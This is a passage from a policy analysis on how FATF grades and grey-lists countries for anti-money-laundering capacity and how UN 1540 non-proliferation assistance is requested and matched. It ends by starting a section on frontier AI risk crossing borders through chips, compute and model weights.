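More than 80 per cent of FATF's members had high or substantial grades for understanding their risks, compared with 19 per cent of countries that belong only to a regional body. This is partly a comparison of rich and poor countries, because FATF chooses members that are important to the world's financial system, and they produce about 85 per cent of global GDP.

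Two features of the report make the contrast between laws and results look sharper than it was. FATF used updated grades for laws but original grades for results, as it does in its ratings table. The rise from 36 to 76 per cent also compares evaluations made under different rules. In the American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), Halliday, Levi and Reuter explain that evaluations from 2003 to 2012 used older standards and an older method.

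### Terrorist financing cases

Many jurisdictions at every income level are weak at prosecuting terrorist financiers. In the January 2025 table, 101 of the 148 jurisdictions (68 per cent) received a low or moderate grade for such prosecutions, meaning they needed fundamental or major improvements. Twenty-nine of the 60 high-income jurisdictions received good grades, but none of the 14 low-income states did.

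All 14 of those states, including Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, received a low grade. Armed groups that the UN lists as terrorists have fought in all three for years, so assessors could not attribute their weak records to a lack of terrorists to investigate. Malawi received the same grade, although it faces far less terrorism.

A donor can probably infer from a low effectiveness rating that Mali's police and courts are weak. A low rating for Malawi could have the same cause, or investigators there may have had little to find. CTED's assessments are ambiguous in the same way.

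### Do the grades measure results?

Despite their name, most of the Outcomes describe what authorities do rather than what results. One covers whether authorities investigate money laundering and prosecute and punish the offenders, and another covers whether they confiscate the proceeds of crime. None measures how much dirty money passes through the country or whether the amount has fallen. A state that doubled its prosecutions might well get a higher grade even if laundering tripled.

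Assessors look at what officials do about money laundering because nobody can reliably count the money laundered. This is a reasonable substitute if more investigation leads to less laundering, but a mutual evaluation does not test that assumption. Before FATF had published its first results under the two scales, Halliday, Levi and Reuter argued in the American Bar Foundation study that nobody can assess a regime that lacks explicit objectives.

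Small economies also face a statistical problem, because assessors may find no terrorist financing cases there even when the police miss none. Suppose that somebody on an imaginary island finances terrorism once every ten years on average, and that the police catch every case. The chance of no cases in the five years before an evaluation is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent.

FATF's assessors do not seem to mark down every state with an empty record. Andorra, the Holy See, Liechtenstein and San Marino have grades of "substantial" for pursuing terrorist financiers, and so does Cambodia. They cannot have earned these grades through many convictions. Presumably they convinced the assessors that they would have noticed a case and acted on it.

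But a country needs records to convince an assessor, which puts poor states at a disadvantage. Under FATF's method, a country has to demonstrate that its system is effective given the risks it faces. One of the 40 Recommendations covers keeping statistics, and 10 of the 14 low-income states have moderate or major shortcomings on it. Some of them may have achieved more than they could prove. Better record-keeping would raise their grades even if their police did nothing different, although it would also help the police.

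### Whether assessors grade alike

Different bodies evaluate different countries, so a grade could depend on which body gives it. GABAC, the regional body for Central Africa, produced the reports on Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gabon and the Republic of the Congo. Of their 66 Outcome grades, 64 were low. Gabon is an upper-middle-income oil producer, yet like Chad it received low grades on all 11 Outcomes. The grades alone can't show whether these states have similar weaknesses that higher income doesn't fix or whether GABAC grades harshly.

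Indonesia provides a better test because two bodies evaluated it under the same method. The Asia/Pacific Group, a regional body, reported in 2018, and FATF in 2023. Both rated it satisfactory on 35 Recommendations, though not exactly the same ones. Nine of the 11 Outcome grades were identical. The grade for confiscation fell from substantial to moderate, and the grade for stopping funds for weapons programmes rose from low to moderate.

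That agreement is reassuring about the consistency of the grades, but it comes from only one country, a large one with plenty of cases for assessors to examine. The second team could also read the first team's report. Two teams would find it harder to agree about a state with three prosecutions and few records.

### What FATF says in reply

FATF expected some of these difficulties when it introduced the Outcome grades. Bjørn Aamo, its president at the time, wrote in FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* that no other standard-setting body had tried to judge how well countries applied its rules, and that the new approach would bring challenges. If FATF had continued to grade laws alone, Kyrgyzstan would have ranked ahead of France.

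On its *Consolidated assessment ratings* page, FATF also warns readers not to use the grades without consulting the detailed reports. Those reports explain whether an empty record comes from a lack of cases or a lack of investigators, which a one-word grade cannot show. The advice is good, but reading 309 pages on one country takes time, and most people who compare countries will use the table.

FATF's more practical answer was to change its evaluations. In the new round, it assesses countries more often and gives more weight to their main risks and circumstances. This should help a small state with little terrorism, if assessors accept its account of the risk. Follow-up now focuses on specific actions. FATF gives countries a "timebound roadmap" for carrying out its main recommendations, and reports go through a worldwide check for quality and consistency before publication (FATF, 2025).

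The follow-up may matter most for poor states, because it could give a government credit for better work before the next evaluation. It could also shorten the time before a bad grade has consequences.

### First results of the new round

As of 26 May 2026, FATF's table for the new round listed seven jurisdictions, none of them low-income or lower-middle-income. The round began in 2024, but regional bodies evaluate nearly all poor countries, and FATF says these bodies will switch to the new round only after finishing their previous one. The results for Malaysia and Serbia, both upper-middle-income states, are the closest evidence so far on poorer states. The table below covers all seven except Singapore.

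| | Recommendations, old round | Recommendations, new round | Outcomes, old round | Outcomes, new round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 36 | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| Belgium | 37 | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| Italy | 38 | 36 | 8 | 8 |
| Latvia | 40 | 39 | 1 | 10 |
| Malaysia | 38 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| Serbia | 40 | 36 | 0 | 7 |

Serbia's change is the most encouraging for poorer states. In the old table, Serbia, much like Kyrgyzstan, had satisfactory grades for all of its laws but none of its results. Less than ten years after its first evaluation, it had seven good Outcomes. Latvia improved even more. In both countries the results rose while the total for laws fell slightly, which fits FATF's view that results take time. Both cases also show that a country with a zero in the old table can improve.

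Another possible explanation for the biggest gains is that MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, became more lenient. It evaluated the two countries that gained most, Latvia and Serbia, while the three countries that FATF evaluated alone stayed level or fell. But MONEYVAL was hardly generous in the first round, and Latvia and Serbia had much more room to improve than Italy did. FATF also redefined some of the Outcomes between the rounds. Previously, one Outcome covered supervisors' work and another covered what businesses did themselves. Now one covers the financial sector and the other covers lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses.

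Serbia and Latvia also had larger and richer administrations than most of the states with no good results. A second evaluation of Malawi, Mauritania or Pakistan would be a fair test of whether good laws eventually lead to good results in poor countries. Many poor states will keep their old grades until they are evaluated again. In January 2025, Ethiopia's Outcome grades still dated from June 2015.

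## Pressure by listing: does the FATF grey list build capacity?

A country with poor FATF grades can end up on the grey list, and its government must carry out agreed reforms to get off it. FATF cannot fine a country or freeze its money. The pressure comes mostly from foreign banks and investors, which check the list before doing business there.

### From a bad evaluation to removal

After an evaluation, FATF's plenary refers a country to its International Co-operation Review Group if the grades meet any one of four tests. The October 2024 edition of FATF's procedures sets them as follows:

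- partially compliant or non-compliant ratings on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations;
- such ratings on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, freezing terrorist assets, checking customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions;
- low or moderate grades on nine or more of the 11 Outcomes, with at least two of them low;
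- low grades on six or more Outcomes.

At least 13 of the 14 low-income states in FATF's January 2025 table would have met the third test. Malawi would have met it despite its good laws, because four of its grades were low. Belgium did not meet it, because it had no low grades.

FATF (2025) describes the stages that follow.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Observation | The country works on the main problems from its evaluation, usually for a year, with outside support |
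| Action plan | If it makes too little progress, a regional Joint Group of FATF and regional-body members drafts a plan in consultation with the government |
| Listing | The government makes a high-level political commitment to finish the plan on time, and FATF adds the country to the grey list |
| Progress reports | The government reports to the Joint Group, which meets three times a year |
| On-site visit | Once the plan is complete, experts visit to check that the reforms work and are likely to last |
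| Removal | FATF's 40 members decide by consensus |

A country that fixes its main problems during the observation period never appears on the list.

The consensus rule can help or hurt a country that wants to leave the grey list. If the Joint Group agrees on a proposal, the plenary can change it only by consensus, so one hostile government cannot block a removal that the group supports. But if the Joint Group is divided and the wider membership cannot agree either, the country stays on the list.

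Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the FATF grey list. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), FATF listed the country on 25 October 2024, with a plan that covered supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. In June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete and approved a visit, and on 30 October it removed the country from the list.

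The need for a site visit can itself keep a country on the list. FATF judged in 2014 that Syria and Yemen had largely carried out their plans, but both stayed on the list for years because war made it too dangerous to send experts.

### How a list without sanctions becomes a cost

FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, explains that FATF asks its members only to consider its findings on grey-listed countries when they assess risk, and tells them not to cut off whole classes of customers. FATF calls for tougher checks only for countries on its "black list", which are Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

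Banks have legal duties that make the grey list hard to ignore. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) points out that a US bank that keeps an account for a foreign bank must assess the foreign country's controls on money laundering and how well it supervises its banks. A listing is an obvious reason to repeat that assessment. The US bank may then ask for more documents, take longer over payments or charge more. The Straits Times' *What are the implications of the assessment report by global financial watchdog* adds that damage to a country's reputation can also impede international aid.

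These costs probably hurt small economies most. Suppose an international bank earns $30,000 a year from handling a small foreign bank's dollar payments and spends $20,000 on checks. If a listing raises that cost to $35,000, the account loses money unless the bank raises its fees. The same extra $15,000 would hardly matter on an account that earns $3 million. Some banks respond by closing such accounts, which FATF says it does not want.

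### How much money stays away

The best-known estimate comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

A country that FATF lists often has other problems that put investors off, such as a debt crisis or a coup. To account for these, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select, from many other influences on capital flows, which ones to hold constant. This is more systematic than choosing them by hand, but it cannot account for an influence that nobody has measured. The IMF issued the paper as research in progress.

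A later study from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, puts the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. As a share of GDP, the IMF estimate is about three to six times as large. The later study uses two methods. The first, similar to the IMF's, follows the same countries over time and adjusts for many other influences. The second compares flows just before and just after FATF publishes its decision, when few other causes would produce a sudden change, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

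The second method probably misses some of the effect. Firms can read a country's evaluation long before FATF lists the country, and *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* acknowledges that some may adjust early. The effect on money leaving the country was smaller and less certain.

In an economy with an annual GDP of $10 billion, capital inflows would fall by $33 million to $65 million a quarter on the lower estimates, and by $190 million on the IMF estimate. The loss of income is smaller, because foreign investors expect their money back with a return. Some of the lost capital may also be criminal money, which the list is meant to deter. Even so, a finance minister who needs to borrow abroad has a strong reason to complete the plan.

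### Laws that come sooner, whether or not a country needs them

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that states listed by FATF made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted states. She attributes much of this effect to banks and investors. Pakistan rapidly overhauled its laws while it was on the list.

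In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), J.C. Sharman argued that developing states adopted a standard package of laws against money laundering because of coercion, imitation and competition for a good reputation, with little evidence that the laws solved a problem at home. A small country with hardly any banks might pass the package just to show foreign banks that it was respectable.

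Morse and Sharman can both be right, because Morse's finding is about the speed of legislation, and states can quickly pass laws that meet no local need. If Sharman is right, however, officials will have little reason to keep using the laws once foreign pressure ends.

FATF's defenders can argue that its action plans now require more than laws. In October 2026, FATF removed four countries from the list. Its president, Giles Thomson, credited the Democratic Republic of the Congo with a better ability to identify and investigate terrorist financing, and Monaco with seizing more suspected criminal property, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. According to a summary of FATF's 2024–25 annual report by the Australian website NGM, 11 listed countries had notably improved their investigations and prosecutions of money laundering, and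 15 had improved supervision and how businesses apply the rules.

### Whether the improvement lasts

FATF removes a country from the grey list because it has completed its action plan, so removal is not separate evidence that the plan built lasting capacity. FATF's experts also visit when the government has the most reason to make an effort. Suppose that before a listing, police open four money laundering investigations a year. They open 20 in the year of the visit and six a year two years later. The experts would see an increase of 16 investigations a year, of which only two would last.

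Outsiders can tell little from Burkina Faso's record about whether grey-listing built capacity. FATF listed the country in February 2021 and removed it in October 2025, together with Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025), a notice to New Zealand businesses, attributes the removals to positive progress on the countries' deficiencies. But Burkina Faso's Outcome grades, none of them above moderate, dated from before its listing, and FATF did not issue new ones when it removed the country. FATF's experts may well have seen real progress, but anyone who wants to confirm it will have to wait for the next evaluation or find the police and court records.

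Nigeria had already been through the process once. FATF took it off the list in 2013 and put it back in February 2023. Relisting is common. Most of the 18 countries on the list after October 2026 had left it at least once before, including Kenya, Nepal and Vietnam, which all left in 2014. So had all four countries that FATF added in 2026:

| Country | Earlier removal | Listed again |
|---|---|---|
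| Kuwait | 2015 | February 2026 |
| Papua New Guinea | 2016 | February 2026 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 2018 | June 2026 |
| Iraq | 2018 | June 2026 |

The relistings show that completing one plan often did not give a country a system that could produce results ten years later. They don't prove that these countries let their systems decay. Many left the list when FATF still judged countries mainly on their laws, and later evaluations also graded their results. A country could therefore keep every reform from its first plan and still fail the harder evaluation that came later.

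Serbia is a more hopeful case. It spent 16 months on the list, from February 2018 to June 2019, and its much better results in the new round of evaluations show that the improvement lasted for several years after it left the list. But Latvia improved even more without being listed, although the threat of a listing may have been enough to prompt its improvement.

Countries still face some pressure after they leave the grey list. The plenary can demand a report if a country's effectiveness has significantly declined, and any member of FATF or a regional body can nominate a country for a new review if it has "substantially backtracked". These powers depend on another government noticing the decline and being willing to raise it.

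The evidence suggests that listing is good at getting governments to do things that ministers can order, such as passing a law, setting up a company register or telling police to open more cases. It seems less effective at keeping trained investigators in their jobs, which takes money every year. A government is more likely to find that money if the work is useful at home. After the foreign experts leave, for example, it has more reason to fund a unit that recovers stolen public money than one that exists only to satisfy FATF.

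### Fairness to poor states

One reason to list poor states is that illicit finance harms them. FATF (2024) argues that the least developed countries suffer most, because corruption, tax evasion and other crimes take billions of dollars a year from services such as health and education. The action plan also helps a government with few staff decide what to do first.

Critics can reply that the penalty falls mainly on people who did nothing wrong. An importer whose payment takes an extra week did not write the country's weak laws and cannot change them. The penalty also does not create investigators. If a government is short of trained staff, a deadline may move them from other work, and FATF's procedures do not account for what the country gave up to meet it.

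FATF has partly accepted the criticism. Its president in 2024, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said small systems should not have to struggle with "an identification that brings its own consequences", according to the trade publication AML Intelligence. In October 2024 FATF announced new criteria for choosing which countries to review, saying it wanted to relieve pressure on the least developed countries.

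### The revised criteria

The four tests still decide which countries qualify for review. Under the new rules, a country that meets one of them becomes a priority for active review only if it is also:

- a FATF member;
- a high-income country with more than two banks; or
- a country with more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly its cash and bank deposits.

The others go into a pool, where their regional bodies follow their progress. FATF can move a country from the pool to active review at any time, and its staff report on the risks in pool countries before each plenary. A poor state in the pool therefore has less to fear from its grades, but it is not exempt from review.

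Countries on the United Nations list of least developed countries get further protection. If one of them has more than $10 billion in broad money and comes under active review, it normally has two years of observation instead of one. The rule on whether to review it at all is less clear. FATF's announcement said that such a country would not be a priority unless FATF agreed that it posed a significant risk. The October 2024 procedures instead sent it to the pool if the review group agreed that it did *not* pose one. When decisions need consensus, a single doubtful member could keep a poor country out of active review under the announcement's wording, but could keep it in under the procedures. FATF amended the procedures again in June 2026, according to FATF (2022).

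Rich countries face stricter treatment than before. De Anda Madrazo said that any FATF member whose grades meet the tests would automatically enter the process. This includes South Africa, which left the list in 2025. The asset threshold will not protect it if its next grades are bad.

The threshold also moves away from the weakest-link argument, because it puts countries with large financial sectors ahead of the poorest ones. But the $10 billion threshold measures the size of a country's financial sector, not its ability to carry out reforms, so a country above it can still lack investigators. The pool could also weaken reform efforts, because a government with no deadline may put less money into the work and donors may give it less attention.

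FATF expects the new criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. It is too early to test that forecast because most poor countries have not yet been evaluated in that round.

### The list at the end of 2026

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. FATF removed four in October and added none, which left 18. Six of these were least developed countries at the time (Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen). The other 12 were Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Lebanon, Papua New Guinea, Syria, Venezuela and Vietnam.

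Vietnam shows that a listing does not always produce quick reform, even in a country with a capable government. FATF listed it in 2023, and by October 2026 its action plan was overdue. FATF said it would consider its next steps if Vietnam did not make tangible improvements by February 2027.

### The project on low-capacity countries

In 2024–25 FATF began a project to find out what low-capacity countries need to build effective systems, and it concluded the project in October 2026. Thomson said that 84 per cent of the Outcome grades in the world's least developed countries were "low", the lowest grade. When so many grades are the same, they are of little use in deciding which of these countries to help first, or with what.

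The October plenary agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries so that they can prioritize the reforms with the greatest effect, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). In the best case, an assessor would tell a country with a cash economy and a serious corruption problem to train investigators first and postpone its rules on cryptocurrency firms. The change will help less if assessors still grade everything and only reorder their recommendations.

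FATF has also given countries outside its membership slightly more of a voice. In June 2026 it held the first meeting of a Global Strategy Group, in which the heads of the regional bodies advise FATF's president. Jamaica and Nigeria have attended plenaries as guests under their own flags, and Barbados, Namibia and Thailand did so for the first time in October. The 40 members still decide whom to list, and they have kept the standards unchanged. A low-capacity country may get to choose a better order for its reforms, but it will still have to meet the same 40 Recommendations.

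## Asking for and giving assistance

A government that lacks trained customs officers, radiation detectors or a finished law can ask others for help. The 1540 Committee matches requests with offers. Providers must supply the money, staff and equipment themselves, and nothing obliges them to answer a request.

### Filing a request

UNICRI, a UN research institute on crime and justice, explains the procedure in a guide for officials:

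1. The government decides whether it wants help from the Committee itself or a match with an outside provider. The Committee's experts can help draft a national report, an action plan or the request itself. Equipment, training and help with legislation come from providers.
2. An official fills in a template, which asks for the purpose of the help, the paragraph of the resolution it relates to, a detailed description, and any related assistance the country has already received.
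3. The country's UN mission sends the template to the Committee. A government can also put the request in its national report or action plan.
4. The Committee publishes the request and looks for a provider whose offer fits.

Tajikistan's request for assistance led to a project. In 2021 Tajik authorities told the International Atomic Energy Agency that they had seized 133 uranium dioxide tablets, weighing 607 grams, from citizens who allegedly planned to sell them at home or in Afghanistan. In *The 1540 Compass*, Fert, Rettori and Papadopoulos of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) describe what followed. Their office, an official provider under the 1540 mechanism since 2019, received Tajikistan's request through the 1540 Committee in August 2022. A year later Tajikistan made a second formal request, to a joint EU-UN facility on terrorist threats. In October 2024 trainees in Dushanbe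 were practising with radiation detectors.

The process took Tajikistan 26 months and two formal requests, even though an official provider had the first request from the start. Tajikistan had a recent smuggling case and knew which border it was worried about, and UNOCT could draw on a facility set up with the European Union. A government that wants "stronger export controls" has none of these advantages.

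UNOCT's staff say the project improved Tajikistan's operational readiness, but they are describing their own work. A log of the detectors' alarms and how guards responded to each one would be better evidence.

### More offers than requests

Offers of help far outnumber new requests. In October 2025 the 1540 Committee (2025) told member states that 46 states and 20 international organisations were offering assistance, and that it had received five requests in the previous year.

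The 1540 Committee's counts of requests for assistance are hard to reconcile. In August 2025 it reported 33 requests for matching from 24 states, including four made in 2024 and none so far in 2025. Yet it had posted requests from Benin and Guatemala on its *What's New?* page in July, and in November it counted five new requests for the year. The August figure excluded requests for the Committee's own help, which the November figure may include.

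The number of requests that providers have met is also unclear. UNICRI's figures for June 2024 add up to 29 requests: 14 from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific, and seven from Latin America and the Caribbean. States made at most four more requests for matching over the next 12 months, which would bring the total to 33. If the two counts cover the same requests, none left the list in that time, so either providers met none or the Committee keeps met requests on the list.

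The number of requests is a poor measure of need. Only one UN member in eight had a listed request for matching, although the Committee's own matrices show large gaps in many more. Some governments give the work a low priority, and others have no one to write the request. Many also get help by other routes, and a government that already works with a donor has little reason to fill in a UN form. Martínez and Buis, who work on the resolution for the Organization of American States (OAS), write that most assistance now bypasses the Committee's mechanism.

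Some of the offers may also be out of date. In 2024 the Committee asked every member state and 39 international organisations to update their offers. By August 2025, two states and one organisation had done so. A provider has no need to reply if its offer is still accurate, but a requesting state cannot tell such an offer from one for a programme that has closed.

### Why offers and needs miss each other

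Matching requests for assistance with offers is a long-standing problem, and the 1540 Committee (2011) recommended that its experts work on it actively. The Global Partnership is a group of donor governments that fund work against weapons of mass destruction. Its *Stimson 1540 Assistance Support Initiative* says that the 2016 review of the resolution revealed "a broken process" for turning requests into partnerships.

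A shortage of projects does not seem to be the main reason that requests for assistance go unmatched. In 2020 the Stimson Center had a database of more than 1,400 non-proliferation assistance programmes and projects, involving over 90 funders and other partners. According to its *Assistance Support Initiative* page, a paper the Center published in 2021 found formal requests still unmatched despite hundreds of activities on offer.

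But a large worldwide total of assistance can hide a local shortage. A course on laboratory safety in Southeast Asia does not help a customs service in Central Africa that wants a cargo scanner. In *Match or Mismatch?*, Cupitt and Vecellio (2019) made a fairer comparison by matching requests for help with border and export controls against projects on the same subjects. They also judged the main datasets on assistance incomplete, so some apparent mismatches may only be gaps in the records.

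Many requests are too vague for a provider to act on. According to the Stimson Center's *The Assistance Support Initiative*, the Committee found that many governments could not get beyond general statements of need to specific requests tied to a plan they could sustain. A provider cannot estimate the cost of a request to "improve border security", but it can accept or refuse a request for 12 hand-held detectors and a two-week course for guards at two named crossings, with the ministry paying for repairs.

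Writing the second kind of request takes the same skills that the state may be asking for. The Stimson Center found that each provider usually had its own complex rules for proposals, so a ministry that approached three providers might have to write three different documents. States looking for help also had no single forum for meeting providers.

The Global Partnership might have been a forum for states that need help to meet those that provide it. The G8 countries founded it in 2002 to work in the former Soviet Union, and the states that wanted help were also members. It later extended its work worldwide and grew to 31 members, but became mainly a group of providers. Many early projects under the Nunn-Lugar programme, the American effort on which the Partnership built, also spent heavily on teaching partners to write and manage proposals. The Stimson Center found no equivalent training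 for the much larger group of states that now need help. It proposed a yearly meeting between providers and states seeking help, and a US office to help applicants with their proposals.

In *Lessons on Successful Assistance Matchmaking for Weapons Nonproliferation*, a student project at the University of Minnesota, Anderson, Campbell and colleagues (2022) blame the Committee's difficulties on the volume and variety of requests. Variety is a plausible cause, since a provider that secures laboratories may know nothing about brokering law. Volume is a less convincing one when only four or five requests arrive in a year.

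The Committee revised its procedures in November 2024 to share requests and process answers faster. This should reduce delays, but it will not make vague requests specific or lead donors to pay for things they do not want.

### What donors want from their programmes

Martínez and Buis say that help given outside the Committee's mechanism tends to follow donors' priorities more than the needs states have listed. American law states such priorities openly. The U.S. Code's *Nonproliferation and Export Control Assistance* provisions cover the kind of work the State Department does through its Export Control and Related Border Security programme (EXBS). The aid is meant to give friendly countries training and equipment to detect and stop proliferation, and also to strengthen their ties with the United States. Two countries with equally weak controls may therefore have very different chances of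 getting help.

The department's non-proliferation bureau has also tried to direct its money to where it sees the greatest danger. In *Reforming Nonproliferation Programming*, a speech published by the New Paradigms Forum, a bureau official said that tight budgets required "threat-based prioritization" and effective programmes. This is a sensible way to spend American money, but the threats are those facing the United States and its partners.

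A State Department call for projects in Africa, for example, seeks to help governments there identify and disrupt networks that may be supplying Russia's war in Ukraine or the industries that support China's military. Officials who learn to trace front companies could use the same skill against arms or drug traffickers. But the project's success would presumably depend on its effect on Russian and Chinese supply networks, and African governments have told the UN that they worry more about small arms and drugs.

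The European Union's two main programmes are Partner-to-Partner, which works on export controls, and the Centres of Excellence, which work with groups of countries on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. UNICRI collaborates with the centres.

UNOCT's training has moved closer to what many poor states want. Its weapons programme began with weapons of mass destruction and now also covers home-made bombs, small arms and drones. It offers courses tailored to each country, workshops, and exercises in which officials talk through an imaginary attack. This range makes it easier for a government to work on a duty it ranks low alongside a problem it already has.

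### Help between developing countries

Some developing countries now provide assistance themselves. In February 2026, India and UNODA held their second annual course on resolution 1540 and strategic trade controls, which ran for four days at India's national customs academy in Palasamudram. More than 20 officials attended from Brunei, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Mauritius, Mongolia, Namibia, Nigeria, Tanzania and Vietnam. They heard from Indian customs officers, trade and biotechnology officials, the national chemical weapons authority and companies.

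A practising Indian customs officer may well give more useful advice than a consultant who has never searched a container. But India has far more industry and many more officials than Mauritius or Namibia, so those two countries could not simply copy its system. The course also gave each country only two or three places, enough to introduce the subject but not to staff a licensing office.

Latin American states have tried a more equal arrangement, in which officials from two or three countries review each other's controls. They compare laws and action plans, then usually visit a customs post or laboratory. Martínez and Buis list these exercises, which the OAS organised:

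- Chile and Colombia in 2017;
- Paraguay and Uruguay in 2019;
- the Dominican Republic and Panama in 2019, with a follow-up in 2022;
- Mexico, Brazil and Chile in 2023;
- Ecuador and Paraguay.

In a peer review, the countries choose what to examine, and a report usually goes to the 1540 Committee. The visits also give officials a colleague abroad they can call, which is useful when only one person in a ministry works on the subject. Martínez and Buis call peer review one of the most efficient ways to promote cooperation in the region. However, they work for the body that runs the reviews, and governments that volunteer are probably keener than most. Countries can also leave their worst problems out of the review.

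The European Union paid for the most recent reviews, so help between developing countries can depend on a rich donor even when the experts come from the region.

### Measuring what assistance achieves

Providers mostly report outputs, such as the number of people they trained or the equipment they delivered. They less often report outcomes, which are changes in what the state does, such as refusing a licence or bringing a case to court.

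| Assistance | Reported output | Outcome worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan's border project | Detectors and trained guards | Detectors still working, and alarms that guards investigated |
| India's 2026 course | More than 20 officials from nine countries | Trainees still in relevant jobs, and shipments they stopped |
| UNODA's online course | Nearly 2,000 users since 2019 | Hard to trace, because anyone can enrol |
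| Latin American peer reviews | Visits and reports | Faults that the country had corrected by a later visit |

UNODA's accounts of the two courses mention no licences refused or cases brought. Four months is too short a time to expect such results from India's course. The online course has been running for seven years, but its users include students and members of the public who will never handle a licence.

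For *WMD Nonproliferation in the Developing World*, the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, asked experts in several regions to judge how well its work to link security aid with development had gone. The results varied between regions, which makes the exercise more credible than uniform praise would have. The Center also says that the new activities "demonstrably aided" implementation of resolution 1540, but it is assessing a project it funded itself.

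A convincing study of assistance would need to compare places that got help with places that didn't. Suppose customs officers at an assisted port held two suspicious shipments in the year before a project and eight in the year after. If a similar port without a project went from two to six, the project probably accounts for about two of the six extra shipments. In the 1540 Committee's matrices, states that started with few recorded measures tended to gain more, whatever their region, so a donor working in one of them could easily have claimed credit for a rise that was happening anyway.

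Secrecy and scarce data make it harder to evaluate assistance. A customs service may not want to publish which shipments it stopped, and a quiet port may stop none for years. An evaluator could still test whether officers recognise a sensitive item, whether the licensing office answers an enquiry and whether the detectors work.

### How the benefits wear off

Trained people change jobs. In 2024, nine states named an official contact for resolution 1540 for the first time, and another 33, about a fifth of all states with contacts, updated theirs. The Committee had been pressing governments to check their entries, so some of the updates may have recorded old changes or just corrected telephone numbers. In 2025, only 19 states, about 12 per cent, updated existing contacts.

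When a country trains only a few officials, even moderate turnover can soon leave it with none. If it sends two officials on a course and each has a one-in-five chance of leaving the job every year, the chance that both have gone after five years is (1 − 0.8⁵)², or about 45 per cent. If the course runs every year, the government can replace them by continuing to send people. Teaching the subject to every recruit at a national customs academy would be safer still.

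Donated equipment has continuing costs that the donation doesn't cover. Radiation detectors need batteries, repairs and regular calibration (checking their readings against a known source). If upkeep costs a tenth of the purchase price each year, a border service that accepts $200,000 worth of detectors has to find $20,000 a year, and over ten years it will spend as much as the donor did. The finance ministry may refuse to pay if it had no part in the original request.

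Donors can also duplicate each other's work. Arms Control Law's *Non-proliferation assistance* describes a meeting on programmes in Africa and expresses surprise at how many organisations were running them, including the African Union, a UN disarmament centre, UNICRI with the EU's Centres of Excellence, and a group of eight East African states. Each may ask a government to name a contact and send people to its workshops. If a ministry has two officials for all UN and disarmament business, every request is likely to fall to them.

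Providers discussed duplication and mapped the pending requests from Latin America and the Caribbean at an OAS meeting in Washington in February 2026. The EU's Partner-to-Partner programme held an online meeting in March to compare export-control projects. The Washington meeting had the better starting point because it identified what states want, which donors cannot learn from a list of their own projects.

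### Tighter budgets in 2025 and 2026

Money for this work became scarcer in 2025 and 2026. In March 2026, UNODA met other UN bodies and regional coordinators, and they discussed sharing costs in what UNODA called an "increasingly constrained and competitive funding environment". Some reported that donors had less to spend. They also found it hard to run joint projects because their organisations had different financial rules.

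Some of the UN's basic support for states also depends on finding new donors. In November 2025, UNODA asked the Global Partnership to support the continued work of its coordinator for Asia and the Pacific. It also proposed an AI tool to help officials identify controlled goods. The tool would suit customs posts that have no engineer, provided someone maintained it. In June 2026, UNODA was still inviting contributions to both.

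UNODA's June account records damage to the UN's own work, such as slower translation, but lists no 1540 project that the cuts had ended. Projects that never start would be even harder to find, because a provider that stops answering requests has nothing to announce.

### When assistance lasts

The longest-running programmes have the support of a permanent organisation. The OAS has supported work on resolution 1540 since 2005, set up a specific programme in 2010 and appointed a full-time coordinator in 2017. This continuity allowed it to return to the Dominican Republic and Panama three years after their first review. Japan held its 32nd Asian Export Control Seminar in February 2026, with officials from 29 countries. An official who misses one meeting or takes over from a colleague can attend the next, though neither record proves that controls improved.

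Work is also more likely to continue where the government has its own use for it. The UAE made progress on export controls when it needed foreign partners for its nuclear power plans, and Tajikistan asked for detectors after finding smugglers with uranium. Donors will find it hard to create such local ownership, but they can look for it before spending money.

A donor can also settle some practical questions before providing equipment. The officers need a law that lets them use it, and a legislative template can help with drafting one. The agreement should say who will train the next group of officers and who will pay for upkeep after the grant ends, preferably with a line in the national budget from the first year. A small state that can't afford the upkeep may do better to share a technical adviser or a repair service with its neighbours than to accept equipment of its own. FATF's planned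 assessments for low-capacity countries could help such a state decide what to ask for first.

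## How frontier AI risk could pass through states with no AI industry

AI duties for every state would be hard to justify if nothing dangerous could pass through states with no AI industry. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Chips, computing time and weights can all cross borders, but each requires different things of the countries it passes through.

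### Counting the states

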